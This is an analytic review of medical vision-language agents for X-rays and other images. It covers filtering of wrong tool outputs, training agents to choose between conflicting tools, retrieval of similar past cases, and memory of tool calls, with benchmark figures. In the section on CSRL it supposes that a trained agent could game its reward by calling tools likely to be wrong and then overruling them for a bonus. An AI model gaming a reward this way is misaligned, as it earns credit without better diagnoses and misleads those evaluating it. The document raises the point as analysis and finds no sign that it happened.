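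Zhang and colleagues calculate the usable information of a set of tool outputs as

log q(y | x, A) − log q(y | x),

where x is the case, A is the set of tool outputs, y is the correct answer, and q is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The result is positive if the outputs make the correct answer more likely and negative if they make it less likely.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.80 without tools. An accurate outline raises this to 0.90, so its value, the change in the natural logarithm of the probability, is +0.12. A wrong outline lowers the probability to 0.20, for a value of −1.39. About 12 outlines like the first would be needed to offset one like the second. A negative value doesn't always mean the model's answer changes, though. If the probability fell only to 0.60, the value would be −0.29, but the correct answer would still be the most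 likely one.

In Xu and colleagues' theory, extra input can't have a negative average value, because they assume that the observer can always ignore it. They call this optional ignorance. Zhang and colleagues argue that a trained VLM lacks this option, because anything in its input can affect its answer. Wrong tool outputs can therefore make the VLM less accurate on average than it would be without any tool outputs.

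A negative value in a single case doesn't prove that the tool was wrong. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) shows that individual values can be negative even when the average can't, for example when a case is mislabelled. An unusual patient could also produce a negative value. Some healthy people have naturally large cups, so an accurate ratio could push the model towards a false diagnosis of glaucoma.

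The formula helps measure harm, but it doesn't explain why a model gives a tool so much weight. Zhang and colleagues' explanation depends on a separate claim that the model can't ignore its input. That claim fits their results and the detector experiment in *ToolGate*. Opus 5's results suggest that some models can largely ignore a tool, but a model that does so also loses the benefit of the tool's correct outputs.

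### A separate checker

To solve this, Zhang and colleagues have one copy of the model decide which outputs another copy sees. The software first puts each output on a "card" with the material behind it. For glaucoma, this is the outline drawn on the photograph, with the ratio. The first copy, called the Checker, compares the cards with the original image and with each other, and chooses which to keep. The second copy, the Solver, answers from the image and the remaining cards.

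The Checker doesn't see the Solver's reasoning or answer, so it can't favour cards because they support the Solver's diagnosis. If the Checker rejects every card, the Solver answers from the image alone. The method requires no training, whereas *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026) trains an agent to work with imperfect tools.

In theory, the best possible filter can't do worse than showing everything or showing nothing, because it could do either. But any particular filter might do worse, so the method still has to be tested.

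### Why compare it with random removal?

A filter can improve accuracy even if it can't recognise a wrong output, because removing some outputs at random will help when most of them are misleading. Comparing the Checker only with a model that sees every output would therefore mix the benefit of seeing fewer outputs with the benefit of seeing better ones.

Zhang and colleagues compare the Checker with a filter that removes the same number of outputs at random in each case. If the Checker keeps one of three outlines for a patient, the random filter also keeps one. Any advantage the Checker has must then come from which outputs it kept rather than how many.

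| What the Solver sees | Glaucoma (balanced accuracy) | Pneumonia (balanced accuracy) | Written questions (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outputs | 63.6% | 67.6% | 65.0% |
| All outputs | 62.7% | 82.1% | 72.3% |
| Random selection of the same size | 63.7% | 80.3% | 71.8% |
| Only the outputs the Checker rejected | 65.9% | 57.9% | 69.7% |
| Outputs the Checker kept | 73.0% | 83.7% | 72.9% |

On the glaucoma task, filtering with the Checker scored 10.3 points higher than showing every tool output. Removing outputs at random gained 1.0 point, and the Checker's choice of better outlines added the other 9.3. On the pneumonia task, most outputs were useful, so removing them at random lowered the score by 1.8 points. The Checker's choices added 3.4 points over random removal, for a net gain of 1.6. On written questions, the gain was about half a point, so filtering helped much more where the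 tools were often wrong.

The comparison may understate the Checker's skill. If the Checker correctly rejects all three outlines, the random filter also removes all three and gets the same result. Any benefit is then attributed to seeing less, even though the Checker had to examine the outlines to recognise that they were all wrong.

The rejected outputs sometimes helped the Solver. On written questions, it scored 4.7 points higher with only the rejected passages than with no passages. Even on the glaucoma task, its balanced accuracy was slightly higher with the rejected outlines than with no outlines, perhaps because outlines that made the optic cup too large helped it find more of the patients with glaucoma.

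Judging the tools' outputs outside the Solver also seems to help. On glaucoma, the system scored 73.0% with the Checker, but only 60.6% when the Solver called the tools itself and read their raw outputs. A ReAct agent with the same model and tools, which had to judge the outputs while working on its answer, scored 54.4%, though part of its disadvantage may come from not using the eight-answer vote.

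### When the checker makes the same mistake

The Checker still accepts some wrong outputs. On the glaucoma task, it accepted 19% of the wrong outlines for patients with the disease and 22% for those without it. When all three outlines were wrong, it would accept at least one about half the time if its mistakes were independent. It also rejected 13% of the correct outlines for patients with glaucoma and 24% for those without it.

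A filter that keeps the wrong outline can be worse than no filter. Suppose two outlines are right and one is wrong, and the Checker keeps only the wrong one. The Solver then receives a single wrong ratio and nothing that contradicts it, whereas without the filter it would have received conflicting ratios.

Using the same model as both Checker and Solver could make such failures more common. If Qwen3-VL-8B can't make out the edge of a cup in a dark photograph, the Checker may accept a wrong outline and the Solver may be unable to correct it. Even if the Checker rejects the outline, the Solver must rely on its own poor reading of the same image. *Coupled or Independent?* (2026) examines such shared faults in medical vision agents.

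In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that six open-weight VLMs, when checking answers to medical image questions, accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average. Each model was more likely to accept its own mistakes than those of other models. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 3.17 times as high when the answer was its own. If it accepted 60% of other models' wrong answers, for example, it would accept about 83% of its own. But it favoured its own correct answers about as strongly, so it may prefer its own answers whether or not they are right.

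This preference shouldn't directly affect Zhang and colleagues' Checker, which judges the outputs of other programs and never sees the Solver's answer. A more worrying result from Jin and colleagues is that when they hid a wrong answer and had the same model solve the problem again, the new answer repeated or was compatible with the original mistake 79.0% of the time. Separating the two copies stops one from influencing the other, but they still have the same weaknesses.

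The Checker has an easier task than the models in that experiment because it can check whether a line follows the edge of the cup without diagnosing the patient. Jin and colleagues also found that checking improved when the model tested a specific visible difference between two possible answers. With their method, models accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best other method they tested.

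The 9.3-point advantage over random removal shows that a model can catch many bad outlines even when it shares the Solver's weaknesses, but not how many of the remaining errors come from those weaknesses. Replacing the Checker with an equally accurate model from another developer, while keeping the Solver and tools the same, would help estimate that number.

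## Can an agent learn which tool to trust?

When one tool reports fluid around the lung on an X-ray and another reports none, the agent has to decide which is right. Zhang and colleagues' Checker does this without any training, by comparing each output with the image. Researchers can also train an agent on cases with known answers, so that it learns which tool tends to be right on which kind of case. In two 2026 studies, agents trained this way became more accurate than any of their tools, although one agent still chose the wrong tool in more than a third of conflicts.

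### The best tool and an ideal selector

In an invented example, three tools answer ten yes-or-no questions:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
| Tool B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 6 |
| Tool C | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 5 |
| Majority vote | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 |
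| Ideal selector | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 9 |

The ideal selector picks a correct tool whenever there is one, so it fails only on case 10. It gets two more cases right than tool A, the best single tool, which is a difference of 20 percentage points. Majority vote does no better than A, because it corrects A's mistake in case 8 but gets case 7 wrong, where only A is right.

An agent could match the ideal selector by following A except in cases 8 and 9, where it would follow B. To do so, it would need something in the image, the question or the tools' outputs that distinguishes those two cases from the others. The ideal selector doesn't need this because it chooses using the true answer. Its score is therefore an upper bound on what an agent can achieve by choosing between the tools, and an agent may not be able to reach it.

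The bound can be high even when the tools are useless. If one tool always answers "yes" and another always answers "no", an ideal selector scores 100%, though neither tool uses the image. *A DEEP analysis of the META-DES framework for dynamic selection* (2015) gives an example with five simple classifiers on an artificial two-class problem. The best classifier was right 53.5% of the time, and an ideal selector would have been right 99.5%.

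*Picking the Right Specialist* (Saha, Strong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 chest X-ray models on 348 multiple-choice questions. The best model scored 63.2%, while an ideal selector, which is right whenever at least one model is right, would score 96.5%. The size of this gap is weak evidence that the models have complementary skills, because an ideal selector would score about 98% on four-option questions even if all 13 models guessed independently. A selector trained for the study scored 72.0%, which closes about a quarter of the gap. Nine of the ten other selection methods tested did worse than always using the best model.

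*Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb, 2026) found that selectors closed even less of the gap between small text models. The best one closed 7.5% to 14.4% of it, depending on the benchmark. That selector had a harder task than a medical agent, though, because it had to choose a model from the question alone, before seeing any answers.

### TEA-CXA: two tools that disagree

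In *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, Huai, Yang and Li (2026) trained an agent called TEA-CXA to choose between two medical VLMs, MedGemma-4B and Lingshu-7B. The agent's core model is Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used 618 multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, training the agent on two thirds of them, testing it on the remaining third, and repeating this until they had tested it on every question.

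The agent was trained by reinforcement learning with several attempts at each question, as MIRA was. It is prompted to pick a tool at random when the two conflict. A correct answer earns 1 point, and a properly written tool call and a properly marked answer earn 0.1 each. Each attempt's score is then compared with the average for the same question. Suppose two attempts follow MedGemma, which is right, and two follow Lingshu, which is wrong. The first two score 1.2 and the others 0.2, so the agent becomes more likely to follow MedGemma on similar questions. The random choice matters because it makes attempts at the same question more likely to follow different tools. If all four had followed the same tool, their scores would have been equal and the agent would have learned nothing from that question.

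The table compares overall accuracy with accuracy in cases where the tools disagreed and one was right. The published percentages are consistent with 174 such cases, which makes it possible to calculate the scores for always following one tool and for an ideal selector. The calculation assumes that the tools gave the same answers inside the agent as they did alone.

| System | All 618 questions | Conflicts with one tool right |
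|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained, no tools | 52.4% | – |
| Always follow MedGemma | 66.7% | 43.7% |
| Always follow Lingshu | 70.2% | 56.3% |
| Untrained agent with both tools | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| MedRAX method, same model and tools | 69.6% | 57.5% |
| TEA-CXA | 73.8% | 63.8% |
| Ideal selector | 82.5% | 100% |

An untrained agent with both tools did no better than Lingshu alone. The MedRAX method resolved conflicts about as well as always following Lingshu. TEA-CXA did better than both, but it was still wrong in 36% of the conflicts, either because it followed the wrong tool or because it gave some other wrong answer.

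TEA-CXA answered 22 more questions correctly than Lingshu did. Better choices when the tools disagreed account for 13 of these. The other nine must come from questions that both tools got wrong, so the agent sometimes found an answer that neither tool had given. Its own reading of X-rays may have improved during training. When Huai and colleagues trained the same core model without tools, its accuracy rose from 52.4% to 62.8%.

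TEA-CXA's lead over MedRAX in conflicts is uncertain. With 174 conflicts, the margin of error on TEA-CXA's 63.8% is about 7 points either way. The lead also depends on the source of the questions. On OpenI, one of three sources and the origin of about two thirds of the conflicts, TEA-CXA chose correctly 56.3% of the time, compared with 55.5% for MedRAX.

In one published case, Lingshu produced a wrong answer with a detailed explanation, and MedGemma produced the right answer with none. The untrained agent followed Lingshu, while TEA-CXA followed MedGemma. Huai and colleagues conclude that their agent relies on what it has learned about the tools' reliability instead of on how convincing an output looks. The case is consistent with that conclusion, but one example can't establish it.

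### CSRL: when to overrule the majority

CSRL, the training method in *Mind the Tool Failures*, uses six tools. They are CheXagent, CheXzero, MedKLIP and three versions of the DenseNet classifier, each trained on different X-rays. The core model is again Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each X-ray and disease, the agent consults the tools and gives a probability that the disease is present. Its reward is

1 − (p − y)² + override + format,

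where p is the agent's probability and y is 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. The first part, 1 − (p − y)², favours honest probabilities. If 70% of patients like this one have the disease, answering 0.7 earns 0.79 on average, while answering 1.0 earns only 0.70.

The override term is +0.1 if the agent is right and the majority of the tools it called is wrong, −0.1 if the reverse is true, and 0 otherwise. The format term is 0.1 for a properly written answer. Suppose four of six tools report no disease. If the disease is present, an agent that overrules the majority and answers 0.7 receives 0.91 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.11, while one that follows the majority and answers 0.3 receives 0.51 + 0.1 = 0.61. If the disease is absent, the first agent receives 0.51 and the second 1.01. The agent therefore benefits from overruling the majority only when it has good reason to think the majority is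 wrong.

Only the tools that the agent calls count towards the majority, so the agent could exploit the rule by calling tools that are likely to be wrong and then overruling them to earn the bonus. The paper's proof that the bonus leads to better diagnoses assumes that the majority's error rate doesn't depend on the agent. There is no sign that the agent exploited the rule this way, and the bonus is small.

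CSRL also trains the agent more often on cases where the tools disagree, because it can't learn which to trust when all six give the same answer. Average accuracy on three of the test sets fell by 2.2 points without these extra cases, compared with 0.9 points without the override bonus.

### Accuracy and F1 on six test sets

The researchers trained the agent on two large American collections, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. They tested it on held-out X-rays from both and on four other sets. These are the averages over all six:

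| Method | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untrained, no tools | 0.729 | 0.257 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no tools | 0.750 | 0.530 |
| CheXzero, the best single tool | 0.747 | 0.510 |
| Best tool for each disease | 0.734 | 0.518 |
| Majority vote, ties count as "no disease" | 0.776 | 0.528 |
| Majority vote, ties count as "disease" | 0.709 | 0.497 |
| CSRL | 0.822 | 0.578 |

Unlike accuracy, F1 does not count healthy patients correctly identified as healthy. Both scores are needed because methods with similar accuracy can differ widely in F1. The untrained Qwen model's accuracy is close to CheXzero's, but its F1 is half as high, perhaps because it rarely reported a disease. Good methods can also differ in this way. On VinDr-CXR, a Vietnamese collection, CSRL and majority vote had almost the same accuracy (0.935 and 0.934), but CSRL's F1 was 0.482 and majority vote's was 0.409.

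Majority vote is a demanding baseline because it needs no training and was more accurate on average than any single tool. However, its accuracy depends heavily on how ties are counted, since six tools can split three to three. Counting ties as "disease" lowers its accuracy by 6.7 points, more than CSRL's lead of 4.6. Part of that lead could therefore come from learning when to answer "no" in close cases. CSRL's higher F1 is evidence that it learned more than this, since answering "no" more often would tend to miss sick patients.

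On its own, Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly better than the best single tool. The study didn't test it with the tools, and stronger models now exist, so the results don't show how much a current model would gain from this kind of training.

### Most of the gain comes with three tools

The researchers also limited how many tools the agent could call. These averages cover only CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR and ChestX-ray14:

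| Maximum number of tools | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.703 | 0.524 |
| 2 | 0.712 | 0.527 |
| 3 | 0.776 | 0.543 |
| 4 | 0.773 | 0.547 |
| 5 | 0.773 | 0.544 |
| 6 | 0.778 | 0.558 |

Going from one tool to three produced nearly all of the gain in accuracy and a little over half of the gain in F1. Using more tools also takes more computing time, so three may be a sensible choice if accuracy is the goal. Tools beyond the third seem more useful for finding disease, although the differences between four, five and six tools are small.

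The average combines very different results from the test sets. With one tool, the agent scored almost the same as CheXagent alone, so it had probably learned to call CheXagent nearly every time. That worked on MIMIC-CXR, where accuracy was 0.816 with one tool and 0.810 with six. On ChestX-ray14, which was not used in training, accuracy was only 0.507 with one tool and 0.690 with three. A third tool helped in large part because it stopped the agent from depending on one that did badly on unfamiliar X-rays.

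### Trust in a tool or in its output

Zhang and colleagues object that training teaches an agent to trust a tool in general, but the agent needs to judge each output. An agent that has learned to rely on a good tool would still be vulnerable to evidence hijacking when that tool made a rare mistake.

The objection applies fully to a fixed rule, such as using the best tool for each disease. On the RSNA test, which covers only pneumonia, that rule scored exactly the same as CheXagent, so it had evidently chosen CheXagent. CheXagent was the most accurate tool on both training collections but the least accurate of the six on RSNA, at 0.492. CSRL scored 0.772 on the same X-rays, so it can't have been following a fixed preference for CheXagent.

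Both trained agents also see the image and all the outputs they request, so they could in principle judge each case separately, but neither study tested whether they do. One test would be to rerun the agents without the image. If they chose the same tools as before, they would be relying on the question and the pattern of outputs, not on whether each output matched the X-ray.

### A new hospital, scanner or tool

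The TEA-CXA and CSRL studies used only chest X-rays, so their results don't show how well learned trust would work with other kinds of medical images. In similar work, *EchoMERIT* (2026) describes an agent for heart ultrasound that corrects tool outputs and checks them against formulas and clinical guidelines, and *PathoSage* (2026) deals with conflicting tools in pathology.

TEA-CXA and CSRL also don't show how well an agent's learned trust in its tools would carry over to many new hospitals. TEA-CXA trained and tested its agent on questions from the same three sources. Four of CSRL's six test sets were new to the agent, but three of those four contain X-rays from a US National Institutes of Health collection that one of the DenseNet tools had been trained on.

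A larger comparison suggests that the best tool changes from place to place. In *Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten classifiers, including several of CSRL's tools, on 12 X-ray collections from six countries. No model was best for every country or every finding. They set each model to catch 95% of sick patients and measured the share of healthy patients it cleared. This share was lower at hospitals whose X-rays the models had never seen than on public test sets, by 15 percentage points for DenseNet and 9 for MedKLIP. An agent that had learned how the two compare on public data could therefore favour the wrong one in a new hospital.

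Even an update to the same machine can reverse the order. Cai, Golatta and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of updated imaging software*, tested models that use ultrasound measurements of stiffness to identify breast cancer. They measured 385 patients with both the old and the new version of the scanner's software. The score is the chance that a model rates a random cancer above a random harmless lump:

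| Model | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| MARS | 0.894 | 0.847 |
| XGBoost | 0.872 | 0.934 |

The models had not changed. An agent that had learned to prefer MARS would have been relying on the worse model after the update, although the small difference between the models under the old software may have been due to chance.

An update to a tool could have the same effect. In *RadAgent*, Roschewitz, Styppa and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to use ten tools on chest CT scans. They describe such training as a way to optimise agents for their specific environments. If a tool changes, what the agent has learned may no longer apply.

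Some models can adapt without retraining if they learn that a tool has failed. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave four models three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools and silently changed which group worked. After a switch to a group that had never worked, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite left out the working group in 57% of turns. GPT-5.5 left it out in only 13%, largely because it often called all three groups. When Ye told the models to reuse the last tool that had worked and switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's score for keeping to the working group rose from 0.14 to 0.86 out of 1, while Gemini's rose only from 0.25 to 0.32.

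Those tools reported whether each call had worked. An X-ray classifier can give a wrong answer without reporting an error, so the agent may get no sign that it failed. To update its trust in the classifier, the agent needs cases with confirmed diagnoses, either taken on the new scanner or run through the new version of the tool.

An agent could need many cases to learn which tool to trust. In Huai and colleagues' test, Lingshu was right in 98 of the 174 conflicts and MedGemma in 76, a difference that could be due to chance. At the same rates, an agent would need about 240 such conflicts, from roughly 850 questions with known answers, to be reasonably confident which tool is better overall. It would need many more to learn which is better for each disease.

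Hospitals could collect some of these answers through routine checks. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has classified as normal. But if the tools usually agree, most of a random selection wouldn't help an agent learn which tool to trust. It would be more efficient to have radiologists read the cases where the tools disagree, plus a smaller random sample to catch mistakes that all the tools share.

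## Does looking up similar earlier cases help?

An agent can treat similar patients' images and diagnoses as evidence about the present patient, or it can use earlier cases to check which tools were useful for similar questions. Showing a model similar patients can raise its accuracy a lot, but it can also lead the model to report an earlier patient's findings as the present patient's. Remembering which tools were useful has produced smaller gains, of about one to three percentage points on ChestAgentBench. Part of that gain may come from storing other questions about the same patients who appear in the test questions.

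### How software finds similar images

An image encoder turns each stored image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for images that look alike. To compare two embeddings a and b, the software usually computes their cosine similarity:

(a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if each image had only two numbers, (3, 4) and (4, 3) would have a similarity of (12 + 12) / (5 × 5), or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. A nearest-neighbour search computes the similarity between the new image and every stored one and returns the highest-scoring images with their diagnoses or reports.

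An agent can use a tool to search for similar earlier cases. Zhang and colleagues' pneumonia system had such a tool, but they did not report its effect separately. The clearest measurements come from simpler tests that put these cases directly into a model's prompt.

### Wound photographs

Martvel, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Wound Classification with Small Multimodal Language Models*, asked VLMs to sort photographs into types of wound, such as burns and pressure ulcers. These are the accuracies for Qwen 3.5 27B on two collections:

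| What the model saw | Kaggle (250 test photos) | Medetec (90 test photos) |
|---|---|---|
| The photo alone | 58.0% | 36.7% |
| Plus 10 random labelled photos | 63.6% | 38.9% |
| Plus the 10 most similar labelled photos | 86.0% | 63.3% |
| No VLM, only a vote of the 10 neighbours' labels | 70.8% | 46.7% |

Random examples helped a little, perhaps by showing the model what the labels meant, but most of the gain came from choosing similar ones. The model also did more than count the labels of these neighbours. On the Kaggle photos, it was right in 96.0% of the cases where the neighbours' vote was right and in 61.6% of those where the vote was wrong. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 0.8B, reached only 32.8% with the same neighbours and would have done far better by copying their vote.

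The vote was wrong for 73 photos, and the 27B model also got 28 of these wrong. It might have classified some of those 28 correctly without the neighbours, but the published figures don't show how many.

Part of the gain could also come from near-duplicates. Martvel and colleagues removed mirrored copies, which made up half of the Kaggle collection, but chose the test photos at random, so one photo of a wound could be in the test set and another in the store. Near-duplicates probably don't explain the whole gain. When they cut the store to a quarter of its size, accuracy was still 76.9%, a gain of 19 points instead of 28. If each test photo had depended on a single near-duplicate in the store, the gain should have fallen to about 7 points. But a wound with many photos would usually still have at least one in the smaller store.

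### When the neighbour has a different disease

*When Retrieval Hurts* (Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from retrieval directly. LLaVA-1.5 7B, an old general-purpose vision-language model, wrote reports for 100 chest X-rays. No patient had X-rays in both the test set and the store of earlier cases. The model saw the X-ray alone, with the reports of the three most similar X-rays in the store, or with three reports chosen to conflict with the patient's true findings.

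| Reports shown | F1 for findings | Reports with at least one false finding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.201 | 32% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.402 | 80% |
| Deliberately mismatched | 0.043 | 98% |

Giving the model the nearest neighbours' reports doubled its F1 score but also made false findings far more common. The score could rise despite the false findings because the model had missed most findings on its own. In 55 of the 100 cases, the model with the neighbours' reports mentioned a real finding that it had missed without them. In 76 cases, it reported something that was in a neighbour's report but not in the patient's own, although chance overlap would account for about 18 of those.

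Much of this was copying. Of the reports written with nearest neighbours, 95% contained a run of at least eight words that appeared in a neighbour's report but not in the patient's own. The copied details included a catheter in a particular position and a missing right breast.

Of the 28 test X-rays with no listed disease, 24 (86%) got at least one neighbour with a disease. Idoko and colleagues conclude that image similarity mostly reflects anatomy and how the X-ray was taken. But the mix of stored X-rays could also explain this result. If only 28% of the stored X-rays were normal, as in the test set, three neighbours picked at random would include an abnormal one about 98% of the time. The search did somewhat better, at 86%.

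A stricter similarity threshold would not have solved the problem. False findings from neighbours were about as common in the quarter of cases with the most similar top neighbour (84%) as in the quarter with the least similar one (80%). Filtering by disease looked more promising. In a simulation, keeping only reports whose findings overlapped enough with the patient's true findings removed 61% of the false findings in the retrieved reports and lost none of the useful ones. A real agent wouldn't know the true findings. It could estimate them with its X-ray classifier, but a wrong classification would then select the wrong neighbours, and their reports would seem to confirm the error.

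### Neighbours that point to different answers

In *LVLM-Aware Multimodal Retrieval for RAG-Based Medical Diagnosis with General-Purpose Models*, Mazor and Hope (2025) give an example in which a model misclassified a benign breast ultrasound after being shown a cancerous one. They trained the search to rank images higher if those images led the model to the right answer. Averaged over five classification tasks, Qwen2-VL 7B was 59% accurate without retrieval, 64% with an ordinary search and 67% with the trained one.

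The trained search helped most when different retrieved cases led the model to different answers. Average accuracy was then 40% without retrieval, 45% with the ordinary search and 58% with the trained one. When all the retrieved cases led to the same answer, accuracy was 70% with either search.

Always choosing the best retrieved image would have raised the overall figure from 67% to 71%. Mazor and Hope asked OpenAI's o3 to pick the most informative image, but this generally did worse than combining the answers from all of them. As with conflicting tools, the useful evidence was often available, but the model couldn't reliably identify it.

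### A memory of which tools worked

Chest X-ray agents normally start each case with no record of earlier ones. *Evo-MedAgent* (Shen, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a basic weakness. EATS, which Li and colleagues added to the MedRAX agent, also tries to fix it. EATS shows the agent its earlier tool calls, their arguments, and how useful each call seemed, but not the earlier patients' images or diagnoses.

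Suppose the agent gets an invented question about a 62-year-old smoker with a cough and no fever, and has to choose which abnormality the X-ray shows. EATS then works as follows:

1. The VLM reads the question and its answer options and writes tags in six fields: question type, symptoms, demographics, risk factors, findings, and anything the question explicitly rules out. Here the tags would include "detection", "cough", "smoking" and, under ruled-out symptoms, "fever".
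2. A text encoder turns the tags into a vector of 384 numbers.
3. The software compares this vector with those of all stored cases. It keeps cases with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, up to a maximum of three.
4. The agent receives the tool calls from those cases, with their scores, and works on the question as usual. If no case reaches 0.99, it works without a memory.
5. After the agent answers, the same VLM grades each tool call, and the software stores the new record.

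With Qwen3-VL 32B, the search found a match for only 33.1% of questions. All the tag lists share the same format, which may raise their similarity and make the 0.99 threshold less strict than it sounds.

### How the agent grades itself

The VLM grades each tool call −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of five criteria, and the call's score is the average of the five grades. It is instructed not to judge whether the final answer is correct. The two right-hand columns show how it might grade an invented case in which one tool wrongly reports a collapsed lung, another correctly reports none, and the agent relies on the wrong report.

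| Criterion | What it asks | Wrong output, believed | Right output, dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance | Does the output address the question? | 1 | 1 |
| New information | Does it add anything to the question? | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnostic value | Does it help separate the possible diagnoses? | 1 | −0.5 |
| Citation | Did the agent's reasoning use it accurately? | 1 | −0.5 |
| Consistency | Does it fit the agent's answer? | 1 | −1 |
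| Score | | 1.0 | 0.0 |

The memory would then recommend the tool that caused the mistake. The rubric lowers the score for clinically incorrect findings only if the VLM recognises them, which it has just failed to do.

To test this weakness, Li and colleagues replaced the self-grades with scores based on the true answers. Accuracy was 65.1% with these scores and 65.2% with self-grades. They conclude that the agent can build a useful memory without true answers. That may be right, but the two accuracies would also be similar if the scores hardly mattered and the agent benefited only from seeing which tools and arguments it had used before.

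The self-grades seem to measure something other than accuracy. Without memory, LLaVA-Med's calls had an average score of 0.44 and CheXagent's only 0.07, yet CheXagent is the more accurate of the two when each is tested alone on ChestAgentBench. The highest average, 0.65, went to the phrase grounder, which draws a box around whatever finding the agent names. Such a box can easily look relevant and fit the answer even if the agent named the wrong disease. These comparisons don't prove that the grades are wrong, because a tool can be useful in an agent without doing well alone.

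### How large is the gain?

Li and colleagues compared the same agent with and without memory on the 2,500 ChestAgentBench questions:

| Core model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 56.8% | 57.6% | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 64.0% | 65.2% | +1.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.1% | 85.7% | +2.6 |

In these runs, the memory started empty and grew as the agent worked through the test. Three runs of Qwen3-VL 32B with the questions in random order also averaged 65.2%, so the order made little difference.

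The memory returned no cases for two thirds of the questions, so nearly all of the gain must come from the other third. This implies a gain of about 3.6 points on those questions for Qwen3-VL 32B. If GPT-5.5 retrieved cases equally often, its gain on them would be almost 8 points. It gets only about 17% of questions wrong without memory, so the records would have to eliminate nearly half of its mistakes on those questions, a surprisingly large effect for a list of past tool calls.

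Li and colleagues also ran a cross-validation with Qwen3-VL 32B. They divided the questions into five parts, or folds, and tested the agent on each fold with a fixed memory built from the other four. Average accuracy rose from 64.0% to 65.0%, with standard deviations of 1.8 and 1.6 points between folds. Those figures describe how much the folds differ in difficulty. The change within each fold is a better guide to the effect of memory:

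| Fold | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 65.1% | 64.5% | 61.3% | 63.3% | 65.9% |
| With memory | 66.6% | 62.9% | 64.6% | 66.7% | 64.3% |
| Change | +1.5 | −1.6 | +3.3 | +3.4 | −1.6 |

Memory lowered accuracy in two of the five folds. The average gain was 1 point, with a margin of error of about 3 points when estimated only from the changes in these five folds, so this test is compatible with no gain.

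The main results may also be slightly inflated, because they use the best of five combinations of threshold and maximum number of cases that Li and colleagues tried on ChestAgentBench itself. Accuracy across the five ranged from 64.3% to 65.2%. With up to ten cases instead of three, it was 64.3%, barely above that of the agent without memory.

The gains on other tests varied. Accuracy rose from 66.2% to 69.7% on CheXbench, a set of 618 chest X-ray questions, and from 79.8% to 87.7% on 114 questions from SLAKE, a difference of only nine questions. When the agent wrote reports, macro-averaged F1 over 14 labels went from 32.8% to 32.9%.

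### Fewer calls, but not always better checks

Memory made the agent somewhat more efficient. Calls to the report generator fell from 2.06 to 1.78 per question and calls to the classifier from 2.54 to 2.40, while phrase-grounding calls rose from 3.36 to 3.44. Time per question fell by 10%, from 64.1 to 57.6 seconds. Dropping repeated report-generator and classifier calls on the same image should not reduce accuracy.

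With memory, the agent also followed a LLaVA-Med call with a classifier call less often (16% of the time, down from 29%) and with another LLaVA-Med call more often (18%, up from 5%). Li and colleagues interpret this as the agent learning to use a reliable tool in more depth. But calling LLaVA-Med again is a weaker check than calling a different tool, and LLaVA-Med is the less accurate of the two tools with published scores. Its description also includes a warning about chest X-rays.

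### Similar questions, different patients

EATS computes similarity from the question's text and never compares the images. Two patients of the same age with the same symptoms can have identical tags even if one X-ray is sharp and the other is blurred, or if one shows a large mass and the other a faint one. Those differences can determine whether a tool works. If the request is only "write a report for this X-ray", it contains no information about the patient, so all such requests would match each other.

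The answer options also affect the tags. If a question lists pneumothorax, effusion and fracture as options, all three can become tags, although the patient may have only one of them. The search can then match two questions because they share wrong options.

Searching by tags appears to work slightly better than searching by the raw question text. Li and colleagues measured 65.2% accuracy with the tags and 64.7% with the question text, although the difference of about 12 questions could be due to chance. They did not test a search that used the image.

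### Other questions about the same patient

Fallahpour and colleagues made the 2,500 questions from 675 patient cases, or about 3.7 per case. When the agent answers them all and stores each one, at least 1,825 questions (73%) come after another question about the same patient, whatever the order. The cross-validation may also have tested the agent on patients already in its memory, because Li and colleagues don't mention keeping each patient's questions in one fold. If they assigned questions to folds at random, a patient with four questions would almost always have some in the memory and some in the test.

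This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into what the system learned from. EATS doesn't store diagnoses, but its stored tool-call arguments can reveal them. Suppose the agent answers one question by using the phrase grounder to find a "mass in the left lung", and gives that call a high score. If a second question about the same patient has similar tags, the agent retrieves this record, which shows what to look for. It would then score higher than on a patient with no stored records, and the gain from memory would look larger than it is.

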